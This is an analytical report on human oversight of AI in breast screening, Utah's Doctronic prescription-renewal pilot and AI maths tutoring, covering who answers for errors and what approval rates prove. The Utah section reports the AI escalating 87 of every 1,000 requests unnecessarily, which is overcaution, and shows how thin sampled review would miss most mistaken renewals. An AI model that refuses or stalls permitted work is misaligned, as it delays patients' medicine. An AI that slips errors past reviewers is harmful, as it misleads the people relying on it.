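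*d* also varies. It may be lowest for the faintest cancers, which the software is also most likely to miss, and it may fall as *p* falls, because people are worse at noticing rare failures.

### Whether a person and an AI together beat either alone

MASAI shows that radiologists with AI can do at least as well as two radiologists without it. It had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show what the radiologists contributed.

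Another screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, did compare these arrangements. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with AI found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2 per cent fewer. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that, in past mammograms from five British screening services, Google's AI caught 54.1 per cent of cancers and the first human reader caught 43.7 per cent, but the AI cleared slightly fewer healthy women. AI therefore finds more cancers than a single radiologist in some settings, but it has not clearly done better than a good team.

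Results elsewhere in medicine are mixed. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis of 52 studies, in which Liu and colleagues found that AI generally improved clinicians' work, but that clinicians and AI together outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. In an experiment with 227 radiologists, an AI outperformed 78 per cent of them, yet seeing its output did not improve their accuracy on average. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the experiment, attributed this to radiologists giving the AI too little weight, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. He proposed that the AI read the cases it is confident about and that clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure.

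Pairs seem to do well when the person can improve a draft. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, healthcare professionals rated written explanations about end-of-life care. They gave good marks for medical validity to an estimated 85 per cent of AI drafts revised by physicians, 65 per cent of explanations by physicians alone and 53 per cent of those by AI alone. These ratings don't show how the explanations affect families. Most of the 140 studies in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* also report benefits from working together, but they usually measured short-term task performance rather than what happened to patients.

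If an AI does better alone than with a reviewer, requiring a person to review every case harms some patients. A hospital can still make someone answerable by naming an overseer, as Thompson proposes, without having her change the software's individual decisions for the worse. Requiring a reviewer mainly to have someone to blame would create a moral crumple zone.

A better reason to involve people is that software can start to fail without anyone noticing. When British researchers ran Google's AI on live cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the data differed enough from the earlier records that they had to recalibrate its threshold. To catch such a problem, people have to compare the software's results with what later happens to patients, and perhaps read a random sample of scans in full. This is a strong reason to monitor even very good software, but not to have people review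 every case.

Radiologists' decisions still matter in breast screening. In the full trial, the software flagged 655 mammograms as extra-high-risk, and radiologists recalled only 38.9 per cent of those women. Automatic recall would have brought in about 400 more, many of them probably healthy. AJMC's *Change is Coming* reports that MASAI's lead author, Jessie Gommers, says the trial's results do not support replacing radiologists. The human reading is hardest to justify at scores of 1 to 7, where radiologists found six cancers in some 30,000 mammograms, but the trial did not test removing it.

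### Who answers for a cancer that one reader missed

In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old woman's mammogram gets a score of 6. One radiologist reads it and clears her. Under the old system, a second radiologist would also have read it. Fourteen months later, she finds a lump that turns out to be cancer.

The second radiologist might not have helped. *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* divides interval cancers into those that a reader missed, those that showed only minimal signs, those that a mammogram could not show and those that developed later. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20 to 30 per cent of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that Lång's team is still reviewing which of MASAI's interval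 cancers were visible in retrospect.

If the woman's cancer was plainly visible, the radiologist is at fault. She had the whole image, the training to read it and the authority to recall the woman, and a score of 6 does not excuse overlooking an obvious tumour. If the signs were faint, the radiologist has a better defence. Competent readers miss faint signs, which is why programmes use two readers, and she did not choose to work alone or to see a low score before she looked.

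Lång and colleagues observe that leaving the recall decision to radiologists fits established legal requirements, while using AI alone remains legally uncertain. Having a radiologist decide helps patients by limiting false alarms, but it also attaches her name to every missed cancer, so she is still the easiest person to blame.

The programme decided that only mammograms with a score of 10 would go to a second reader. It knew that a few women with lower scores would have cancer, so by Thompson's test it cannot plead ignorance. But it can defend the decision because, on MASAI's evidence, the arrangement finds more cancers overall, and a programme that kept double reading would miss cancers in other women. The programme therefore owes the woman an explanation but is probably not to blame for the threshold, provided it tested the software on its own mammograms and keeps monitoring the results.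 It would be to blame if it had raised the threshold to save money without checking how many more cancers it would miss.

The developer is responsible for whether the scores reflect the level of risk it says they do. One cancer with a score of 6 does not prove that the software is defective, because a low score does not rule out cancer. But the developer would be at fault if it knew that the software gave misleadingly low scores to a particular type of cancer or group of women and did not tell its customers. If new equipment at the clinic distorts the scores, the developer and the screening programme may share the fault, because the developer should explain how to check for this and the programme should do the checking.

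The programme is mostly responsible for the missing second reader, because only the programme could have provided one. MASAI's invitation letters told women about the trial, and 172 declined to take part. In routine use, a woman may know much less. Lund University points out that the examination feels the same to her, so unless the programme tells her that only one radiologist read her mammogram, she has no reason to ask why.

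## Prescription renewals in Utah: an AI that acts unless it escalates

In the Swedish screening trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram, but Utah has agreed to a pilot by the company Doctronic in which an AI system would eventually renew prescriptions for long-term conditions by itself, involving a doctor only when a request looked doubtful. As of about August 2026, doctors were still approving every renewal before it went to a pharmacy.

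The pilot addresses a real problem. People who run out of refills and can't get an appointment may stop taking their medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites estimates that 22 per cent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and that not taking medicines as prescribed contributes to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States.

### What the AI checks

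The state and Doctronic signed the terms in October 2025, and the service went live in mid-December, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) allows the AI to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. The original list of about 190 drugs includes common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, along with birth control, blood thinners and two drugs for dementia.

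A patient signs in to a website and proves her identity through an outside service. She uploads a photograph of her pill bottle or its label, and the software checks it against records from Surescripts, a national prescription network. A chatbot then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and supplements, recent changes in her health and any lab tests the drug requires. The software applies clinical guidelines to her answers and either renews the prescription or escalates the request to a doctor.

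The AI must escalate if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if the case is complex or falls outside the guidelines. According to Medical Economics, worrying symptoms and possible drug interactions also trigger escalation. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. But if the software can't read the label in her photograph or match it to her name, she gets only an email address for technical support. Some patients who struggle to photograph the label will be among those who most need a doctor.

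Most of these triggers depend on what the patient reports. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the state's medical licensing board, raised this in May, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). A patient may leave out part of her history, deliberately or not. Someone who takes donepezil for Alzheimer's disease may not remember that she fainted last week, and the agreement doesn't provide for a relative to answer with her.

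The pharmacist sees that an AI generated the renewal and can send it to a Doctronic doctor if something worries her. Once doctors stop reviewing renewals in advance, she will be the only professional who sees most of them before the patient takes the drug. She may know the patient, but the agreement does not require Doctronic to show her what the patient told the chatbot.

### How the doctors' review shrinks

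The agreement reduces the doctors' part in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone |
| Three | Everyone after that | A monthly sample of 5 to 10 per cent |

Later accounts differ from this table. A state spokesperson said that doctors must review the first 250 prescriptions of each class of medicine, according to a MedPage Today report reposted by Awesome Capital (2026). The drug list has at least nine classes, so doctors would review at least 2,250 prescriptions, a much better test than 250 patients. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of only 10 per cent of cases, which would remove most of the review the agreement promises.

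Fierce Healthcare found that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after it began. But in July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that Doctronic expected to fully automate renewals soon.

Reviewing a renewal afterwards protects the patient only if the doctor does it quickly. A delay of a few days probably matters little for a vitamin D tablet, but it could matter for a blood thinner. Reviewing only a sample of renewals protects the individual patient even less. Suppose the AI renews 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 10 of them are mistakes. A 5 per cent sample would miss every mistake about 60 per cent of the time, and a 10 per cent sample about a third of the time. Over a year, the samples would give the state a rough idea of how often the AI errs, but at least nine in ten of the patients with a mistaken renewal would get no review.

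That could still be reasonable if mistakes are so rare that reviewing each renewal would prevent too little harm to be worthwhile. But whether review is worthwhile will differ between vitamin D and blood thinners, and the agreement sets the same sampling rate for both.

### Which rules the state waived

Utah's licensing division promised not to enforce certain rules against Doctronic for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more, rather than giving its AI a medical licence. As long as the company follows the agreed procedure, the division will not pursue it for letting unlicensed software authorise renewals or for breaking some telehealth rules. One duty the division lifted is to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Doctronic promised to log every step of the AI's decisions for review, but the agreement does not give patients a right to see the log.

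The division also agreed not to discipline a doctor merely because her name is on the AI's renewals, as long as she does not deal with the patient or with other providers. It would be unfair to take away her licence over a decision she never saw. But the waiver allows a doctor's name to appear on a prescription she has not looked at, and a patient who sees her name could easily think she has.

Despite the waiver, the agreement preserves every legal remedy for people the AI harms, including the right to sue. It also requires Doctronic to cover claims against the state offices that approved the pilot. The state's AI office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

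### The first five months

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28 per cent, and doctors considered 69 per cent of the escalations appropriate. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*, which quotes the state's data sheet, gives the same agreement and escalation figures. For every 1,000 requests, the state's figures work out as follows.

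| What the AI did | What the reviewing doctor concluded | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Renewal was appropriate | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | More information was needed | 65 |
| Escalated | Escalation was appropriate | 193 |
| Escalated | Escalation was overly cautious | 87 |

In the 65 cases where the first doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, a second doctor also reviewed the request. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, leads with the finding that at least one of the two doctors accepted the AI's recommendation 97 per cent of the time. That leaves about 22 renewals per 1,000 requests that neither doctor would approve on the information available. If the AI were acting alone and doctors sampled 5 to 10 per cent of its renewals, they would see one or two of those 22.

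The 97 per cent figure is biased in the AI's favour because only disputed renewals went to a second doctor, whose opinion could raise the score but not lower it. Second doctors would probably have questioned some of the 655 undisputed renewals if they had reviewed those too.

Still, the AI did much better than a program that simply approved everything. Out of every 1,000 requests, there were 258 that a doctor was not ready to approve. Such a program would have renewed all 258, while the AI renewed 65. But the AI also escalated 87 requests unnecessarily, and each unnecessary escalation takes up a doctor's time and may delay a patient's medicine. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. A looser setting might also approve some of the 193 requests that the AI was right to escalate. The state's AI office wrote in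 the data sheet that it was in no hurry to reduce the overcaution, which seems sensible.

### What agreement with a doctor proves

Suppose a 71-year-old man takes apixaban, a blood thinner on the list, and has started taking ibuprofen for a sore knee. He bought the ibuprofen without a prescription, so Surescripts has no record of it. When the chatbot asks what else he takes, he thinks only of his prescriptions and answers "nothing". The AI recommends renewal, and the reviewing doctor reads the same answers and agrees. This case would count as a success in the state's figures, although taking the two drugs together could make him bleed.

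Agreement therefore shows that the AI usually drew the conclusion a doctor would draw from the same information, not that the information was complete or that patients did well. The state asked reviewers whether renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered, so they had little chance of finding what it had missed.

The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, warned the licensing board that agreement rates alone do not establish safety and that doctors may trust the AI too much. The trial in Pakistan provides some support for that warning, since trained physicians often followed planted errors. In a better test, outside doctors would decide each request before seeing the AI's recommendation, and they would have the patient's full medical record in at least some cases. The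 state has begun an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare.

Doctors are also an inconsistent standard for judging the AI. In about two-thirds of the disputed renewals, the second doctor agreed with the AI rather than with the first doctor. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, notes that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is a good sign for the AI, but it could also mean that some doctors approve renewals too readily.

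Rare harm is hard to rule out. If doctors reviewed 250 renewals and found no dangerous mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 80. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page about the pilot, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctors had approved every renewal until then, so that record reflects the combined performance of the AI and its reviewers. Doctronic itself analysed the cases in which the AI and the doctors disagreed, and rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found weaknesses. The office also acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

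The evidence before the launch was weaker still, because Doctronic's proposal relied on its own staff's study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's main diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 per cent of them, but diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a drug is still safe. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the service opened.

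### The doctors' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members called for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that every renewal requires a fresh judgment about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling a drug without that judgment may spend years on outdated treatment.

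The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that doctors were reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that medical specialists had vetted the plan before launch, that the board's role was advisory, and that the board should have approved its letter in a public meeting. The board unanimously ratified the letter at its public meeting in May. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

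The state's reply fairly answers the demand for immediate suspension. It does not answer the objection to the later phases, because they would reduce the safeguard of a doctor's review. The American College of Physicians objected to that reduction, asking the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe, effective and fair, with clear lines of responsibility.

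Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that supported suspension, doubts the value of even the current review. It fears that doctors under pressure to work quickly will approve renewals without properly checking them, and it wants records of when they overrule the AI. The first results are mildly reassuring, since reviewers questioned 9 per cent of the recommended renewals, but nobody has published how long they spend on each one.

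### Whether the AI needs the patient's health record

Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but not reliably why a doctor prescribed them, the results of the patient's latest blood tests or whether a doctor has since told the patient to stop taking them. A full health record might show failing kidneys, a new pregnancy or a bad reaction to a single dose. Critics of the pilot want the AI to have that record before it renews any prescription.

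The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied in its May memorandum that ordinary renewals often happen without full records. Emergency doctors and telehealth companies prescribe for patients whose records they can't see. A clinician covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without studying each one closely, and Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill without reaching the prescriber. Requiring full records would hold the AI to a higher standard than several human services meet.

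The office weakened this argument in the same document by conceding that an emergency doctor can examine the patient, that a local pharmacist may know her, and that records matter most in long-term care, which the pilot provides. It then considered requiring the records, encouraging patients to share them, or changing nothing.

It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients, on their first or second visit, to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment. If a patient declined both, the AI could still handle her request, and Doctronic would note her reason. The office feared that a strict rule would shut out the people who most need the service, including those with no regular doctor. But the strict option also allowed a free telehealth appointment in place of the record, so it would have excluded only people who refused both, and a patient without a doctor could still have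 used the service after one call. A call takes time and would not produce old blood tests, but it seems a small burden for having a doctor speak to each patient once.

The office also argued that records would add little because the list already excluded the drugs for which they matter most. Yet it proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and requiring current laboratory results before the AI could renew three drugs that prevent blood clots. For chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, it wanted a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill. If those drugs need test results, the original list had not excluded every drug for which records matter. The proposals themselves are good. For apixaban, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, planned procedures and drugs such as aspirin and ibuprofen, and escalate if the patient answered yes to any. Those questions would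 make the man with the sore knee much more likely to remember to mention his ibuprofen.

Utah has also made refills easier without software. Since 6 May 2026, patients have been able to refill prescriptions for non-controlled drugs for up to two years (Sheard and Harvey, 2026, *August 2026 Utah State Newsletter*). This reduces the need for Doctronic's service. It also makes the AI look more careful by comparison, because the AI asks about side effects at every renewal, while a patient with a two-year prescription may collect her pills many times without anyone asking.

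### When the AI should admit doubt

An AI that acts alone has to recognise its own doubtful cases. One method is to estimate the probability that a renewal is right and escalate whenever the estimate falls below a threshold, such as 98 per cent. This works only if the AI's estimates are calibrated. Suppose it gives each of 1,000 requests an estimate of 98 per cent. If the estimates are calibrated, about 20 of those renewals will be wrong. If the AI is overconfident and only 90 per cent are right, 100 will be wrong, and the AI will have escalated none of them.

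*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) argues that no AI should prescribe on its own without such a mechanism, and notes that language models tend to be overconfident. Utah's agreement mentions "predetermined safety thresholds" but gives no figures, and it does not require Doctronic to show that the AI's confidence is calibrated. While doctors review every renewal in the pilot, researchers could check this by grouping the cases by the AI's confidence and counting how many the doctors accept in each group. Even an AI that is well calibrated on average would not help the man taking ibuprofen, because nothing in his answers gives it a reason to doubt them.

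LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 US prescribers, three-quarters of them physicians and most of the rest nurse practitioners. Of the respondents, 67.4 per cent would not permit AI to prescribe without calibrated escalation, though this does not mean they would permit it with escalation. No more than about 5 per cent supported AI prescribing without a clinician's sign-off for new prescriptions or for refills of high-risk drugs. Support was highest, at 23.5 per cent, for refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions.

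They also rated an AI with badly calibrated escalation as less safe than one that never escalates. This is a little surprising, since even poor escalation should catch some problems, but they may have worried that people would rely on it and stop checking for themselves. Only 5.3 per cent thought AI companies should have primary responsibility for setting the escalation threshold. In Utah, Doctronic proposed the escalation rules, but the state approved them and must approve any changes in writing.

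The researchers then asked what a clinician should see when the AI escalates. In a scenario where ambiguous evidence supported more than one treatment, 71.0 per cent wanted the AI to show the competing options and 15.3 per cent wanted no recommendation. In a scenario where the AI had seen too few similar patients to judge, the share who wanted no recommendation rose to 46.9 per cent, while 36.9 per cent wanted the options.

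This distinction makes sense because a comparison helps a doctor choose between two blood pressure drugs that would suit a patient equally well. If the patient takes a combination of drugs that the AI has hardly ever seen, its suggestion may be little better than a guess, and the doctor may follow it anyway. But preferences don't show which display leads to better decisions. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians who saw that the AI had withheld its answer left more sick patients untreated.

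Most respondents came from one university hospital system, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. The survey is therefore better evidence of what worries clinicians than of how many American prescribers share each view.

Utah's first results suggest that LaRocco and colleagues' conditions would leave an AI more autonomy than they believe. They expect the result to resemble a closely supervised tool, but a system that escalates 28 per cent of requests, many of them unnecessarily, would still settle most renewals without a doctor.

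### Who answers for a bad renewal

As long as doctors approve every renewal, the doctor who signs would normally be responsible for a mistake. If the man had mentioned ibuprofen in his answers and she had overlooked it, she would be at fault. If he had not mentioned it, she could reasonably say she had no way to know, and Doctronic would face the harder questions because it decides what the chatbot asks.

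Once the AI renews prescriptions by itself, Doctronic will be even more clearly answerable, because the agreement makes it fully responsible for monitoring and operating the service. Doctronic also designed the questions and profits from the renewals. If it failed to ask about ibuprofen by name after the state had told it to, it could hardly plead ignorance. If it did ask and the man said no, perhaps nobody would be to blame, but Doctronic would still owe him an explanation, and its log should show him what the AI asked and what he answered. The state would owe the public an explanation for approving the questions and the reduced review.

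The clinicians in LaRocco and colleagues' survey assigned blame similarly. They read four versions of a case in which an AI issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious reaction, then rated the responsibility of five parties from 0 to 5. In every version, they rated the developer, the regulator and the health system as more responsible on average than the clinician and the patient. The gap was smallest when the AI had low confidence and escalated the case, and the clinician agreed with it.

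When the AI did not escalate, respondents blamed the developer 0.29 points more if the AI had been highly confident. When it did escalate, they blamed the clinician 0.16 points less if it had been confident. These differences are small, and clinicians have an interest in blaming companies. But the pattern is reasonable, because a clinician who receives a case marked as doubtful has been warned and can act on the warning. Respondents also held the patient least responsible throughout, although she had consented to the AI.

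In its public terms of service, however, Doctronic stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that its service created a doctor-patient relationship, and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, the state's AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause entirely and lifting the other limits for renewals under the pilot. The office's later slides for the medical board list updated liability terms among the improvements.

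Doctronic also has what it calls a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Such a policy could help a harmed patient, since a young company may not have the money to compensate a stroke victim. The insurer would also have a reason to examine the AI's errors and charge more if they were common. But liability insurance usually pays only when the company is liable, so under the original terms the policy could have covered very little. The policy also does not settle whether a court would judge the AI as it judges a doctor. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts had not worked this out, mostly because they had not been asked to.

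### Bills to let AI prescribe

Utah waived its rules for one company for a limited time, but some lawmakers want to change the rules permanently. H.R. 238, introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let a government-authorised AI qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs. Perrone reports that legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have proposed licensing AI medical services, and that many of their bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a pro-AI think tank. The institute's health policy director attributes opposition to the economic fears of doctors and other health workers. Doctors do have income at stake, but their objections about blood thinners and missing test results still need an answer.

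Federal regulators have left much of this to the states. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees software that works as a medical device, while states oversee the practice of medicine. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine and would not tell Perrone whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA said it had not authorised any AI chatbot.

Utah's AI office lists licensing AIs among its ideas for long-term regulation. The FDA would evaluate an AI's training, the state would monitor the AI through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would discipline it afterwards. Suspending an AI's licence would protect all its patients at once, which suspending one doctor cannot do. It could also leave thousands of people without their usual way of getting medicine on the same day, so the state would need doctors ready to take over their renewals.

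## Two ways to pair an AI with a human tutor

A tutoring session consists of many short messages, each of which a child may read within seconds, rather than a single decision like a prescription renewal. Researchers have tested two ways for a tutor and an AI to share the work of messaging a child, both in online maths lessons for schoolchildren. With Tutor CoPilot, the tutor writes to the child and can ask the AI for suggestions. On the British platform Eedi, the AI drafts the messages and the tutor decides whether to send them.

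### Tutor CoPilot: the tutor asks for suggestions

Suppose a pupil gets a problem wrong and his tutor isn't sure how to explain why. She clicks a button, and the software removes both their names from the last ten chat messages and sends them, with the lesson topic, to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. The model suggests three replies, each using a different teaching strategy, such as simplifying the question or setting a similar problem. The tutor can send one, edit it, ask for another version or ignore all three, and the pupil sees only what she sends.

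Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Tutor CoPilot*, tested the tool between March and May 2024 with FEV Tutor, an American online tutoring company. They randomly gave 388 of 783 tutors access to it. The 1,013 pupils, in grades 3 to 6, attended nine schools in a southern US district and had scored below grade level on the previous year's state test. (An early draft of *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) gave 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils, roughly the numbers originally selected.)

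Each session ended with a short test that the pupil had to pass without help before moving on. Pupils passed in 66 per cent of sessions when the tutor had access to the tool and 62 per cent when the tutor did not. Among the lowest-rated third of tutors, the pass rate was 65 per cent with access and 56 per cent without. The benefit shrank as tutors' ratings rose. This is plausible because a weaker tutor has more to gain from a good suggestion, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

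Tutors used the tool in only about 29 per cent of the sessions where it was available. Wang and colleagues estimate that using it raised the pass rate by 14 percentage points. They found no effect on end-of-year maths scores, but most pupils had met a tutor with the tool only a few times, if at all, so the study could hardly have detected one. Wang, the lead author, also worked part-time for FEV Tutor to build the tool.

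A tutor using Tutor CoPilot reads the pupil's mistake before she sees any suggestions and then has to choose among three, which probably makes her less likely to send one unread. Tutors did find some suggestions "too smart" for the child's age and had to simplify them. But a tutor who doesn't realise that her explanation is poor has no reason to click the button for suggestions, a problem Penda also had with the first version of its software. The tutors who seem to gain most from the suggestions may also be the least able to recognise a bad one.

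### Eedi: the AI drafts and the tutor approves

On Eedi, a chat starts when a pupil chooses a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Eedi has matched each wrong answer to a common misconception. It sends the question, the pupil's answer and the likely misconception to LearnLM, a Google language model trained for teaching, with instructions to ask short questions and not give away the answer. LearnLM drafts a message, and a tutor approves, edits or replaces it before the pupil sees it. LearnLM drafts another message after each reply, and a typical session has about eight drafts.

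In one session, LearnLM drafted a message asking whether the pupil was saying that the highest common factor of 6 and 9 was 2. The tutor changed the 2 to a 3, the right answer, and sent the rest unchanged.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a seven-week trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. After a wrong answer, one group got a pre-written hint and the other got a chat. For each chat, the platform chose at random whether the tutor wrote the messages or supervised LearnLM. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers, and ten had more than ten years' experience.

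| What pupils did after a wrong answer | With a written hint | With a tutor alone | With LearnLM and a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the same question right on a second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got at least one later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best test of learning because pupils answered a new question without help. LearnLM's advantage over tutors alone was 5.5 percentage points, but the plausible range is from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The trial also measured this learning only on the same day as the chat.

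Eedi's *AI in Education #7* suggests that LearnLM did well because it asked pupils to reflect on their own thinking, while experienced tutors tended to spot the misconception and fix it quickly. KION reports that pupils also had longer conversations when LearnLM was drafting, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time. But some tutors said they picked up ideas from LearnLM's drafts. If they used those ideas when tutoring alone, the trial would understate LearnLM's advantage. Eedi's *Launched* describes the findings as indicative rather than conclusive.

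### What a high approval rate shows

Tutors approved 2,691 of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts, or 74.4 per cent, without changing anything. The published figure is 76.4 per cent because it includes drafts with edits of one or two characters, nearly all of them changes to emojis. Correcting the highest common factor from 2 to 3 also changes only one character, so a draft with that maths error counts towards the published figure.

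The most common reason for an edit, at 44 per cent, was the pace of the conversation. LearnLM often kept asking questions after the pupil had understood and wanted to leave. Another 34 per cent of edits made the facts or context clearer, and 20 per cent changed the tone.

After the trial, the tutors reviewed drafts and found no harmful content and five factual errors. The LearnLM Team report the errors as 0.1 per cent of all drafts, but the review appears to have covered only the 926 drafts that tutors had changed. If so, tutors had already caught those five errors, and nobody counted any they missed. If they caught only one error in ten, there were about 50, and 45 reached pupils, yet the approval rate would be almost the same as if they had caught every error.

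A high approval rate can mean that the AI wrote good messages, that the tutors stopped checking, or both. In this trial, the drafts were probably good. Tutors changed a quarter of them and caught an error as small as one wrong digit, which suggests they were reading the drafts, and the pupils learned at least as much as they did from tutors alone. *StudentBench* (2026) also found that AI tutors working without human review matched human tutors in preparing people for the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants, though these were not schoolchildren.

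Tutors also showed signs of the growing trust that can lead to automation bias. They became more comfortable with AI during the trial, and one said she was disappointed when a session came without AI suggestions. Because they knew they were in a study, they may also have checked the suggestions more carefully than they would in ordinary work.

A better measurement would have independent teachers read a random sample of the messages that tutors had approved unchanged. If they read 500 and found errors in two, that would imply about 11 errors among all 2,691 approved messages, and the five that tutors had caught would be roughly a third of the total. An estimate from such small numbers would be rough, so Eedi could also plant known errors in the drafts, provided that none could reach a pupil. Recording how long each approval took would also show when a tutor had approved a message too quickly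 to have read it.

Eedi should examine these results for each tutor separately, because an average approval rate of 74 per cent could include a tutor who approves everything. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026) looked at 1,349 pieces of AI feedback that 117 teachers had edited, and found marked differences between teachers.

Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* conclude from the trial that AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own". The trial can't show this, because a tutor could change any message. Eedi's second trial, which began in 2026 with 1,525 pupils at ten schools, has the same limitation, since tutors review every message in both AI groups. A group that received unchecked messages would show what the review adds, but a school might reasonably refuse to take part.

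*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) cites two studies in which people and AI together tutored middle-school maths better than AI alone. But the people may have helped by encouraging students rather than by catching errors.

### When one tutor supervises more chats

After the main trial, Eedi and Google ran a simulation to see how many chats a tutor could handle at once. Six tutors played pupils and started a new chat every minute until the tutors answering them could no longer keep up. Tutors writing their own messages managed an average of 2.3 chats, and tutors supervising LearnLM managed 3.5.

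The LearnLM Team estimate that a supervising tutor could handle about 41 sessions an hour. With about eight drafts per session, she would have 11 seconds per draft to read the pupil's reply, remember which problem he is working on and judge the draft. With ten chats at the same pace, she would have less than four seconds. The simulation did not measure how many errors tutors missed as their workload grew.

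Companies have a financial reason to increase that workload. In the simulation, supervising LearnLM cut the cost of a session by only 14 per cent, from about £1.00 to 86p. Eedi tells customers that its AI tutor is as effective as its best human tutors "at a fraction of the cost". To save that much, each tutor would have to supervise many more pupils or check far fewer messages. Eedi is moving towards a system in which the AI replies by itself and a human moderator gets an alert if a conversation goes off track.

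Such an alert might not catch the errors that tutors caught in the trial. A pupil who reads that the highest common factor of 6 and 9 is 2 may believe it and carry on. Eedi has the right answer to each question, so software could check the AI's messages against it. But software would have difficulty detecting when a bored pupil has had enough questions.

Another option is to let the pupil ask for a human tutor. *Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026) registers a trial of Eedi in 28 UK schools for the 2026–27 school year. The AI starts a dialogue after a wrong answer, and a human tutor joins when the pupil asks for help. The registration does not specify whether tutors also check the AI's messages. If they don't, a tutor joins only when the pupil asks, and a child who has just learned something false has no reason to ask.

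Many pupils also don't ask for help when they know they are stuck. Oreopoulos and Low (*One Click Away*, 2026) ran a two-year school experiment with Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor. Almost all the pupils tried it, but the median pupil messaged it in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Pupils' gains were similar to those from Khan Academy practice without AI. Children may be more willing to ask a person than a chatbot, but a company should test that before relying on it.

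### Teachers who use AI in class

Classroom teachers can often check AI material before a lesson, which gives them more time than a tutor has in a live chat. EdSurge's *Why a Teacher in the Loop Isn't Optional in the Classroom* describes a study by Candace Walkington of Southern Methodist University, in which seven middle-school maths teachers, with 521 pupils between them, used ChatGPT to tailor word problems to their pupils' interests. Like the screeners in Allegheny County, the teachers had information that the software lacked, and they kept having to correct its results. For example, a problem about a particular video game worked better than one about video games in general.

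Younger children depend more on that kind of check. Reason's *Invasion of the robot teachers* (2026) reports that New Mexico required pupils from kindergarten to second grade to learn reading skills from Amira, an AI avatar, and that parents have objected. A six-year-old can't be expected to notice when a reading tutor is wrong, and a teacher with a full class can't listen to every child's session.

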